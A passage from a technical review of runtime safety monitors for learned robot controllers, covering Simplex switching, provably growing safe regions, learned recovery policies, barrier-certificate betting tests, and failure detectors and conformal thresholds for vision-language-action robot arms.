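| Simplex without a return | 31 | 31 |
| Simplex, return by one-step score | 3 | 33 |
| Dynamic Simplex | 1 | 6 |

The autopilot failed on the suburban track every time, so it was not a trusted controller in the strict sense. Simplex without a return could not switch back from the autopilot and also failed there every time. With working cameras, most of the benefit came from having any return. Planning the return mattered much more when the camera stayed blocked, presumably because the one-step score kept switching the car back to a controller that relied on the blocked camera. Dynamic Simplex was also faster on the freeway track, with a median time of 362 seconds against 565 for Simplex without a return.

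When the planner searched 2,000 futures instead of 500, the average number of switches fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but the average travel time rose from 197 to 231 seconds. The larger search took 3 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 0.94 seconds for the smaller one.

Luo and colleagues still chose many parts of the design by hand, including the weights, the monitors' thresholds, and the rules that allow a return on main roads, overpasses and freeways but not at intersections or roundabouts. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the data-driven part. Given enough time, the search finds the best option according to its own models, but that option may be unsafe if the models are wrong. The design allows for a proof-based check on the switch to safety, but the experiments did not include one.

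An earlier design from the same university, Vanderbilt, blended two controllers, much as CogRun does. In *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots* (2019), Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues built a one-tenth-scale car in which a neural network and a lane-detection program each proposed a steering angle. When the two angles differed by more than a threshold, the simpler version used a mixture of 80% network and 20% lane detector. The team found these values by trial and error on one track. In the other version, reinforcement learning adjusted the mixing weights and the car's speed, rewarding the car for going fast and penalising it for straying from the centre of the track.

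The fixed weights led to 40% fewer safety violations than the network alone, and the learned weights led to 60% fewer. Neither controller had any guarantee, so the mixture had none either. The lane detector, which mislabelled about 10% of its test images, also supplied the measurement used to compute the reward. An error on a bend could therefore make the car steer wrongly and learn the wrong weights at the same time.

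### Proving more states safe on demand

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, compute the switching boundary from a model of the machine, so that the safety guarantee does not depend on learned predictions. They start from the problem that such proofs make the robot switch to the trusted controller more often than it needs to. No algorithm can work out exactly, in every case, which states a machine will reach, so proof tools compute a set that is somewhat too large. These errors add up and make the proven recoverable region too small.

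Their solution is to begin with a small region and extend it only where the learning policy actually tries to go:

1. Before the robot starts work, a proof tool computes every state that the trusted controller can reach from a chosen set of starting states. If the trusted controller never leaves this set, and the set contains no unsafe state, it becomes the first recoverable region.
2. While the machine works, the monitor checks the predicted result of each command, as Phan and colleagues' rover does, and lets the command through if the result is inside the region.
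3. If the result is outside, the tool enlarges the predicted state a little in every direction and works out what the trusted controller would do from there. If every path avoids the unsafe states and ends in states already proven safe, the tool adds the whole path to the region and the command goes ahead.
4. If this proof fails, the tool searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. If it can prove that a patch works, it adds the patch to the trusted controller.
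5. If no patch works, the trusted controller takes over.

One example is a machine that must keep a quantity *x* between −3 and 8. The first proof covers the region from −1 to 2. When *x* is 2, the learning policy selects an action that would raise it to 4. A new proof shows that the trusted controller can recover from 4, so the region grows to include it. The next action would raise *x* to 6, but the proof fails because the trusted controller would let *x* rise past 8. The search then finds the patch "down, down", which brings *x* back to 4, and the region grows to 6. Another patch extends it to 8, the safety limit.

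The proofs can cover deadlines as well as limits, whereas Real-DRL had the weakness of a guarantee without a deadline. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, the level in the second tank had to return to 0.3 m within 30 time units of falling below 0.12 m. One test controller never added water, so the trusted controller stepped in each time at the last moment when it could still meet the deadline.

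The larger test used a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The trusted controller steered the car to the centre line and stopped it. The first region took about 20 minutes to compute, each later proof took less than a second, and a check that needed no new proof took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap required many proofs, but the number later settled at about 40 per lap. It did not reach zero because the car never began a lap in exactly the same position.

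The engineer must choose how much to enlarge each state into a set of states before trying to prove it safe. Over 15,000 control cycles, the smallest enlargement led to 2,945 successful proofs and 123 interventions by the trusted controller. An enlargement four times as large needed only 803 successful proofs but led to 268 interventions, because a larger set is more likely to contain a state from which the proof fails.

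Even a proof that takes less than a second may be too slow for a moving car. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest letting the trusted controller drive while the proof runs and saving the result for the next time the car is in the same situation. Patches take much longer. Ten simulated laps with patching took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so they recommend doing this work in a simulator before the car is deployed.

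This method keeps its guarantee however bad the learning policy is. If a proof fails, the trusted controller takes over, and only performance suffers. But the guarantee depends on the engineer's model, just as it does with a fixed boundary. The model of the racing car treats it as a point that can change speed instantly, so the proofs would not hold for a real car, which needs time to brake. The engineer also supplies the safety rules, the first trusted controller and the templates for the patches.

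*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) also combines learning with proof. It uses reinforcement learning to search for a switching rule that keeps the untrusted controller in use as much as possible while still guaranteeing safety. On simulated aircraft with complex safety requirements, the resulting rules used the untrusted controller more than existing methods did.

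### Learning which states are recoverable

A proof needs equations of motion, which are hard to write for a robot that sees through a camera and pushes objects around. Such a robot can instead learn from experience which states it can recover from.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one that attempts the task and one that returns the robot to its starting position. The reset policy also learns a value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates how well a reset would go if the robot took action *a* in state *s*. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, *Q* is the probability that the reset will succeed. The system checks *Q* before every action. If the value is below a minimum chosen by the engineer, the system blocks the action and the reset policy takes over.

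At first, the robot can return only from nearby states, so it stays close to the start. As the reset policy improves, more states pass the test and the robot can go farther. In a small grid world, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method reached the same final reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets, and a simulated runner near a cliff needed about a tenth as many.

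Value estimates are least reliable in states the robot has never visited, where it needs them most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train several value functions from different random initialisations. A pessimistic rule blocks an action if any estimate is too low, while an optimistic rule blocks it only if all are. The pessimistic rule should prevent more accidents, but it may stop the robot from exploring enough to learn the task. Neither rule prevents every accident early in training, because a reset policy that has hardly practised can miss a dangerous state.

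Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, reduce this early danger by starting from recorded examples of things going wrong. People can produce these under supervision, or they can come from the robot's earlier tasks. From the recordings, a network learns the risk of each action:

risk now = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *γ* × (average risk at the next step).

Here *c* is 1 if the robot is already breaking a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to dangers further in the future. When the risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. This policy is also learned, with the sole objective of reducing the risk.

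The discount and the threshold together determine how early the switch comes. A violation certain to happen in *k* steps has a risk of *γ*ᵏ. With a threshold of 0.3 and a discount of 0.9, the recovery policy takes control 11 steps before a certain violation. With a discount of 0.8, it takes control only 5 steps before. The engineer chooses both numbers, so the rule still has a hand-set boundary, but on learned risk instead of distance or speed.

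After a takeover, the system records the action the task policy proposed, together with what happened under the recovery policy. If it recorded the recovery action instead, the task policy would never learn what its own proposal led to and might keep proposing the same action. This may also help explain why Phan and colleagues' pendulum policies failed when they learned only from the trusted controller's corrections.

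Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other methods on six simulated tasks, measuring the ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation, and three times better on a real surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images.

These are large improvements, but there is no guarantee if the learned part is wrong. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that the protection works if the risk estimates are correct and the recovery policy reduces the risk. A network that was never trained on a certain kind of accident may rate the actions that lead to it as safe. SAC-Loco's learned predictor of recovery has the same weakness.

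A more cautious option is to learn only the switching rule. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps a simple, hand-designed recovery controller and favours simple models for this rule, so that people can inspect and verify what the system has learned.

### Choosing among several controllers

A monitor that chooses among several controllers has to recognise the situation as well as the danger. *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits* (2020) treats this as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options based on information about the situation. Here, the learner uses the robot's observations to choose between a safe controller and a high-performing one, and it receives separate scores for performance and safety. It has to make some bad choices to learn which controller suits which circumstances.

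*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds proofs to the choice of controller. In its example, a ship identifies its current situation by classifying nearby vessels as one of two types and estimating the distance to the nearest one. The system then considers only controllers that violate no safety property in that situation. If the ship meets conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD), the system tries to build a new controller. It removes the most critical situations from the set the controller has to handle until no violations remain, or gives up after removing too many. The proof then covers only the remaining situations. It also assumes that the ship has identified its situation correctly, so a misclassified vessel could lead to a controller whose proof does not apply.

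A monitor can partly account for this kind of uncertainty. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) considers an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on the ground. The plane has only noisy camera readings of the vehicles' positions. The method uses simulated runs to learn a range for the probability of each change of state, instead of a single number. If the range for a vehicle entering the runway is 2% to 6%, the monitor calculates the risk using whichever value in that range makes the risk highest.

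Skurka and colleagues prove that such a monitor never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor given the same readings, as long as the true probabilities lie inside the learned ranges. The guarantee therefore holds despite small errors in the learned model, but it can fail if a real runway differs from the simulator so much that the true probabilities fall outside those ranges. People also choose the list of possible states and the level of risk that triggers an alarm.

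*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Perkins and Barto in which the learner may switch only among controllers that remain safe in any order. Even a completely wrong choice then wastes time but cannot cause an accident, as long as the model the controllers are based on is right. The difficult work is left to the engineer, who has to design all the controllers and prove that switching between them never destabilises the robot.

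### Testing a learned barrier while the robot runs

A barrier certificate is a function *B* that gives every state a number, roughly a measure of how close the robot is to danger. *B* must never be negative, must be at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of *B*. A robot that starts at *B* = 0.05 will stay safe with a probability of at least 95%, because a non-negative quantity that starts at 0.05 and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 1.

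A neural network can learn such a function from data, but the learned function may break the third condition in states the data did not cover, or when the robot's surroundings change. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) monitors learned certificates during operation and uses the recordings to repair both the certificate and the policy. It covers systems without randomness, where a single forbidden rise in *B* proves an error. In a random system, *B* will sometimes rise by chance even when the certificate is valid, so the monitor has to decide when there have been too many rises.

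Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, make this decision with a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that *B* will rise. After each step, the money changes according to

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + bet × rise in *B*).

The gambler fixes the bet before seeing the rise, and keeps it small enough that the money can never become negative. If the certificate is valid, *B* does not rise on average, so the average multiplier is at most 1 and the gambler cannot expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 to one in 20. For an allowed false-alarm rate *α*, the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 1/*α*. Statisticians call this kind of running score an e-process. The monitor can check it after every step without increasing the total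 chance of a false alarm in a run.

At a rate of 5%, the alarm level is 20. Suppose *B* starts at 0.01 and grows by 20% at each step, and the gambler always makes the largest permitted bet, 1/*B*. Every step then multiplies the evidence by 1.2. The evidence is 18.5 after 16 steps and 22.2 after 17, so the alarm sounds at step 17. By then *B* is only 0.22, well below 1, which marks the edge of the safe set.

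Making the largest bet at every step can set off the alarm too late, because the evidence always equals the current value of *B* divided by its starting value. A robot that starts at *B* = 0.1 would set off the alarm only at *B* = 2, twice the value that marks the edge. Cao and colleagues' adaptive strategy bets more when *B* has been rising recently and stops betting when it has been falling, which protects the evidence during quiet periods.

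They tested both strategies from 1,000 starting points with 1,000 runs each, using a constant alarm level of 20. With a valid certificate, the worst starting point gave false alarms in 0.9% of runs under the adaptive strategy and 4.8% under the simple one. They then disturbed another system so that its certificate became invalid. The adaptive strategy's alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting points, compared with 18% for the simple strategy.

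The bound on false alarms does not depend on how well the barrier was learned, because it applies to the case where the certificate is valid. If the barrier is wrong, the safety guarantee no longer holds, and the monitor is not guaranteed to detect the error in time. Even a valid barrier can be useless. For example, a function that equals 1 everywhere meets all three conditions but provides no safety guarantee and never triggers an alarm. The engineer still chooses the safe set, the measurements the barrier uses, the false-alarm rate, the limits on betting and the response to an alarm.

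### What a stop on alarm achieves

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a large policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In simulation, the robot arm's three tasks were to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. The team introduced six faults. Four rotated the arm's commands by 90 to 180 degrees, and one of those four also made the arm ignore small commands. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force. The team ran each task with each fault from ten starting positions, for a total of 180 faulty runs. When the alarm sounded, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

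| | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 of 180 | 12 of 180 |
| Stop on alarm | 19 of 180 | 10 of 180 |

The stop prevented more than three quarters of the unsafe runs. Task completion fell only slightly, from 6.7% to 5.6%, but only because the faults had already ruined nearly all of the tasks. Stopping limits the damage from a fault but doesn't help the robot put the bottle on the rack.

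The monitor also stopped at least 54 runs in which the arm would have stayed inside the workspace, since it raised 137 alarms and only 83 runs would have been unsafe. The faults were real and the certificate may well have stopped being valid, so these were not false alarms in the statistical sense. The test detects that the certificate no longer fits the robot's behaviour, but it does not predict accidents. With a weaker fault, or one that the policy could work around, the same alarms would have stopped many more runs that would otherwise have completed the task.

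In most of the 19 remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, which was too fast for the evidence to build up. To catch as many of these runs as possible, Cao and colleagues had lowered the alarm level at the start of each run. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, the level began at about 3.7 and rose to 10 by the end. With the level lowered in this way, their theorem allows false alarms in up to 27% of runs. None occurred in the 30 runs without a fault, but that is too few to rule out a rate of several per cent.

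| Alarm level during the run | Highest false-alarm rate the proof allows | Unsafe runs with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Low at first | 27% | 19 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| High at first | 10% | 65 of 180 |

So keeping the stricter guarantee would have at least doubled the number of unsafe runs. Monitoring was also easier in the trial than it would be on a real robot. The barrier used 134 exact values from the simulator, including the positions of all the objects, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. An arm can also safely lock its brakes, whereas a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over.

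To complete the tasks, the robot had to change its behaviour. Cao and colleagues used three extra runs for each repair to measure how the faulty arm responded to commands, then corrected the policy's commands accordingly. With the correction, the arm completed 101 of the 180 runs and left the workspace in one. Stopping early made some repairs harder because it cut the recordings short. For the bowl task under the two largest rotations, 1 of 20 repaired runs succeeded when the alarm level started low, compared with 16 of 20 when it was constant and the recordings were longer.

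## Detecting that a robot arm is out of its depth

A workspace limit like the one in Cao and colleagues' trial helps when an arm's motors or commands are faulty, but it can't detect that the arm is doing the wrong thing inside the workspace. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) gives an example from simulation. The VLA π0.5 had to put a bowl on a plate that had been moved since training. It grasped the bowl successfully, then put it down in the plate's old position. The arm could have done this without breaking any limit on position, speed or force, because its movement was wrong only in relation to the plate.

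A hand-written rule for this task, such as requiring the bowl to end up within 3 cm of the plate, needs a reliable estimate of where the plate is, and it may not apply if the VLA receives a different instruction a minute later. VLAs also often fail on new tasks. *SAFE* reports success rates of 30–60% on tasks they were not trained on, compared with 80–90% on tasks they were.

A monitor for such an arm has to measure something that changes when the policy misreads the scene. It can check whether the policy's internal state looks unfamiliar, whether its plans contradict one another, or whether the situation resembles earlier failures.

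### Distance from the training data

The robot arm's policy is a neural network that turns camera images into lists of numbers, called features. Its last layer turns the final features into movements. If these features are unlike any that the training data produced, the policy is operating in a situation that its training did not cover.

Ordinary distance is a poor measure of this, because some features vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for it. For a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. A departure of 5 is therefore a large one (5 standard deviations) if the feature usually varies by 1, but a small one (half a standard deviation) if it usually varies by 10. For many features at once, the squared distance is

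*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*),

where *f* is the current list of features, *μ* is their average over the training data, and Σ records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adapts this distance to VLAs that produce movements by refining random noise. The noise alters the features even when the camera image stays the same, so the method always computes them from the same noise sample. It also calculates a separate average and spread for each step of the planned movement, and uses the largest distance as the score. The preparation takes a little over an hour of computing on the training data and needs no failed runs.

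Reconstruction error is another measure of novelty. An engineer trains a network to compress familiar images and rebuild them, and a badly rebuilt image counts as unfamiliar. Recent monitors for robot arms use a related method called random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to predict the first network's output on successful runs. The predictions are good for features like those in the successful runs and usually poor for others, so the prediction error serves as the novelty score. Seligmann and colleagues found that, on six real tasks, this method did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance but took 153 minutes to prepare instead of 70.

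All of these scores measure novelty, but a novel scene may be harmless. Lee and Har tested π0.5 in a total of 6,000 runs on 12 sets of simulated tasks with moved objects, new surroundings, or objects of a different colour or size. The AUROC of random network distillation ranged from 0.97 on one set to 0.54, close to chance, on another. For a score based on the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar features, the AUROC was as low as 0.36 on one set, where the failing runs tended to look more familiar than the successful ones.

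Novelty scores do better on a narrow task. Lee and Har trained a real arm to put a green cup in a box and then gave it a black cup. Over 50 runs, random network distillation reached an AUROC of 0.95, the best of five methods. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar features are more likely to coincide with failure when there is one task and a fixed workspace.

### Disagreement between plans

A VLA usually plans a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. In many systems the robot carries out only the first part of the chunk and then plans again, so the end of the old plan overlaps in time with the start of the new one. In familiar conditions, the two plans usually agree where they overlap. If they keep differing significantly, the robot is probably in difficulty.

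Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues at Stanford presented in 2024, combines the detectors for erratic movement and lack of progress mentioned earlier. The erratic-movement detector is a consistency check. At each step, it generates many possible plans and compares their distribution with that of the previous step's plans over the period both sets cover. The progress detector is a vision-language model, a general model that can answer questions about images and video. Sentinel needs no failed runs, but the repeated planning is slow. On one graphics card, π0.5 took 67 ms per plan alone and 224 ms with the consistency check.

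Seligmann and colleagues reduce this computation by comparing only the plans the robot makes anyway. They measure the distance between the gripper positions in the old and new plans, divide it by how far the gripper is about to travel, and average the result over the part of the movement that both plans cover. A 1 cm difference gives a score of 0.1 in a 10 cm movement and 0.5 in a 2 cm movement. A single change of plan can be harmless, so each new score counts for a tenth of a running average. If the disagreement suddenly rises and stays high, the average takes seven rounds of planning to get halfway to its new level.

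FIPER, the method from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combines random network distillation with a measure of how widely the plans scatter when the policy plans many times from the same observation. Plans can scatter harmlessly when there are two good ways to do a task, such as reaching around a cup from the left or the right. Lee and Har instead compare the plans of the original policy and four copies with small random changes to their weights. The copies should still agree where the training data firmly determined the policy's behaviour. Over the 12 sets of tasks, Lee and Har's method had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for FIPER's scatter measure and 0.74 for random network distillation. It needs several extra runs of the network for every plan.

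*VLA-FAIL* combines plan disagreement with feature distance and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per task for each of two policies. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of failures caught. The table gives the results for π0.5.

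| Task | Plan disagreement | Feature distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stacking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Plan disagreement worked best where the arm made fast, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations, as in the block and kitchen tasks. Feature distance tended to detect more failures in which the arm kept repeating the same attempt or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene. It also tended to give earlier warnings, since it needs no running average.

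Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, but their figures support this weakly. For π0.5, plan disagreement alone averages 0.83 over the six tasks and the combination averages 0.77. For the other policy, X-VLA, both average about 0.94, and the combination is somewhat quicker. The combination's clearest advantage is that it adds only 1 to 3 ms to each round of planning.

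Both scores miss an arm that behaves consistently but wrongly, for example by stopping halfway through a task or ignoring part of its instruction, because its features look ordinary and its plans agree with one another. Sentinel's vision-language model is meant to catch these failures by assessing progress on the task instead of the policy's behaviour.

### Learning from failed runs

SAFE uses recorded failures to learn which of a VLA's internal features are associated with failure. In a plot of these features during ten simulated tasks, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region. In one run, the features entered this region only when the robot dropped a pot.

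The detector is a small network with one or two layers. The simpler version gives each moment of the run a value between 0 and 1, and its score is the sum of the values so far. The other version has a memory and outputs a single value between 0 and 1. Both learn from runs that people have labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong. The designers kept the network small so that it would not memorise the training tasks.

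They tested the detector on tasks excluded from its training data. For the three policies run on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, they held out three tasks at random. The table shows the AUROC on unseen tasks for these policies and a fourth policy in another simulator.

| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0, other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running sum | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
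| SAFE, with memory | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Cosine distance to stored features | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Random network distillation | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Sentinel's consistency check | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

On tasks from the training set, training a detector made little difference. The running-sum version of SAFE and the cosine distance both averaged 0.81 over the four settings. On unseen tasks, SAFE fell only to 0.78, while the cosine distance fell to 0.74 and the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.80 to 0.67. SAFE's advantage is therefore mainly that it transfers better to new tasks, and most of that advantage comes from two of the four settings. With π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10, at least one simpler score did slightly better. Even at 0.78, SAFE gives a successful run a higher failure score than a failing one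 more than a fifth of the time.

### Predicting the result of an action

SAFE evaluates the run so far, but a scene can look normal just before a bad movement. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates what the scene will look like after the policy's proposed movement.

1. A detector learns to rate camera images. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers and turns the list into a risk between 0 and 1. In training, the correct answer is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.
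2. The detector is then frozen. A second network, the predictor, learns to forecast the list of numbers that the detector will produce after the proposed movements, usually ten control steps ahead.
3. The same detector rates the forecast, which gives the risk of the proposed movement before the arm makes it.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current risk or the forecast risk crosses its threshold.

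In one simulated run, the gripper turned too far while grasping an object. The forecast set off the alarm, but the current image never did. Liu and colleagues checked that the predictor uses the proposed movements by replacing them with movements from other runs of the same task, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Two other systems from 2026, Foresight and ContactGuard, also rate predicted outcomes, and ContactGuard does so just before the gripper touches an object.

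Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with SAFE and with detectors that use no failed runs. On LIBERO-10, they used 300 runs for training, 50 for choosing settings, 50 successful runs for calibration and 150 for testing. Instead of AUROC, they report balanced accuracy averaged over false-alarm targets from 5% to 25%. Detection time is the fraction of a failing run that has passed when the alarm sounds, and a missed failure counts as 1.

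| Monitor | Trained on failures | Balanced accuracy, OpenVLA | Detection time, OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy, π0 | Detection time, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | no | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| FIPER | no | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| SAFE, running sum | yes | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| ReAP | yes | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Training on failures did not make the monitors more accurate here, but it helped ReAP warn earlier. FIPER was more accurate than ReAP with OpenVLA, and the two monitors were equally accurate with π0. Liu and colleagues used a language model to estimate roughly when each failure began. With OpenVLA, FIPER's alarm came on average almost half a run after that point, while ReAP's came slightly before it.

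They repeated the comparison on eight two-armed tasks for each of two other policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM. With π0.5, FIPER was again more accurate (0.82 against 0.79) and slower (0.49 against 0.31). With Fast-WAM, ReAP was clearly more accurate, at 0.78 against 0.60 for FIPER and 0.64 for the better version of SAFE.

The comparison is not entirely fair to SAFE, because Liu and colleagues retrained it with their own rising risk target instead of its original label, which is 1 at every moment of a failed run. With the original label, the running-sum version reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 with OpenVLA, above ReAP's 0.77, but its detection time was 0.93, which is too late to be of much use for preventing damage. Changing the training label therefore affected SAFE more than switching between SAFE and ReAP affected accuracy.

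ReAP also did well on a real two-armed robot with π0.5, but the tests were small. Each task had 40 test runs:

| Task | Training runs | ReAP | SAFE | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 200 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Stacking plates | 42 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Picking up cubes | 40 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The policy stacked the plates in about three-quarters of its attempts, so the test probably contained around ten failures. Catching one more or one fewer would change the balanced accuracy by about 0.05, so the difference between ReAP and SAFE on that task is not meaningful.

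Transfer to new tasks remains difficult. When Liu and colleagues held back three of the LIBERO-10 tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for random network distillation, 0.65 for SAFE and 0.60 for FIPER. ReAP's result varied by 0.07 between repetitions, so these differences are too small to favour either family. The test was also easier than a real change of task, because the monitors' thresholds came from successful runs of the new tasks.

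### Deriving the threshold

Every one of these scores needs a threshold, and conformal prediction can set it from successful runs alone. A good run causes a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any moment, so only its highest score matters. Lee and Har take the highest score from each of *n* successful runs, sort these scores from smallest to largest, and use the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where

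*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up,

and *α* is the allowed rate of false alarms. With 40 runs and a rate of 5%, (40 + 1) × 0.95 is 38.95, so the threshold is the 39th smallest score.

Suppose the robot makes one more successful run under the same conditions, bringing the number of highest scores to 41. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the old ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, its score is equally likely to take any of the 41 places in the sorted list. It causes a false alarm only if it is above the 39th smallest of the old scores, which means it takes place 40 or 41. The chance of that is 2/41, or 4.9%. If the engineer had chosen the 38th smallest score instead, three places would have led to an alarm, with a chance of 7.3%.

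The derivation makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the network is, but it needs at least 19 successful runs for a 5% target. With 18 runs, the threshold would be the 19th smallest of 18 scores, which doesn't exist. With 20 runs, the threshold is the highest score, so one odd run sets it.

Seligmann and colleagues ran into this problem when they calibrated with 20 runs. On the block task with X-VLA, feature distance ranked the runs well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.83, but at the calibrated threshold it caught only 7% of the failures. Plan disagreement caught 47%. Neither gave a false alarm, as one would expect from a threshold that is too high.

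The 5% is also an average over all possible sets of calibration runs, and an unrepresentative set can produce a higher rate. With 40 runs, there is about an 8% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%, which happens when at most one of the 40 scores falls in the top tenth of scores for all possible good runs. The guarantee also does not limit missed failures. A monitor that scored each run at random would meet the 5% target but detect failures no better than chance.

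Combining two monitors weakens the guarantee. If each may give false alarms on 5% of successful runs and an alarm from either one counts, the combined rate can reach 10%. Liu and colleagues show this effect at a target of 15%. With OpenVLA, ReAP's image detector gave false alarms on 14 of 75 successful runs, its predictor on 13, and the two combined on 21, or 28%. An engineer who wants 5% overall can calibrate each monitor at 2.5%, but then needs at least 39 successful runs for calibration.

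### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold suits a score that stays level in good runs. The running-sum score in SAFE can only grow, so a threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm at the end of a good run would be too high to catch an early failure. Other scores rise and fall with the phases of a task, because touching or grasping an object normally looks riskier than moving through empty space.

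SAFE and ReAP therefore use a band, a threshold that varies over time. Liu and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They split the successful calibration runs into two groups, with about 30% in one and 70% in the other.
2. From the smaller group, they compute the average score *μ* and a typical deviation *m* at each point in the run.
3. For each run in the larger group, they find the moment when the score is furthest above the average, measured in units of *m*.
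4. They choose a number *q* that is larger than this excess in, say, 95% of those runs. The threshold at each moment is *μ* + *q* × *m*.

If the average score is 2 with a deviation of 0.5 early in the run, and 6 with a deviation of 1 later, then *q* = 2 gives thresholds of 3 and 8. Because the third step uses the worst moment of each run, the band limits false alarms over the whole run.

A simpler method sets a separate 95% limit at each moment, but this gives a good run many chances to cross a limit. In Liu and colleagues' tests of the image detector with OpenVLA, separate limits cut the detection time from 0.45 to 0.15, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.62, so many of the earlier alarms must have been false.

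A band also needs a way to match moments in different runs. Liu and colleagues got the best results by measuring time as a fraction of the average length of a successful run. With this method, the monitor may apply the limit for grasping while the arm is still reaching if the robot works more slowly than usual. Seligmann and colleagues prefer a constant threshold because their drawer task varied greatly in length, and Lee and Har prefer one because a change of scene can alter the robot's speed.

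### When new runs do not resemble the old ones

The conformal guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. If the threshold is 4.8 and dimmer lighting adds 2 to every score, a good run that would have peaked at 3 now peaks at 5 and sets off a false alarm. A distribution shift can also make the monitor miss a failure, because a policy that ignores a change in the scene and repeats a memorised movement may produce steady plans and low scores. The betting test on barrier certificates requires a certificate instead of calibration runs.

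Lee and Har set thresholds from 50 successful runs in familiar scenes and tested them unchanged in altered scenes. In one set of tasks with new surroundings, the distance to familiar clusters had an AUROC of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.68. Any score with that AUROC has some threshold that gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.84, so the score could still separate good runs from bad ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. In another set with moved objects, random network distillation itself separated the runs poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60, and its balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing.

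In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to repair SAFE by including changed conditions in its data. In simulation, they add irrelevant objects or reword the instruction without changing its meaning, for example from "pick up the cube" to "grab the cube". They then rerun the policy under the new conditions and use the results to train the detector and set its band. On a real arm, they also change the background and the arrangement of the objects.

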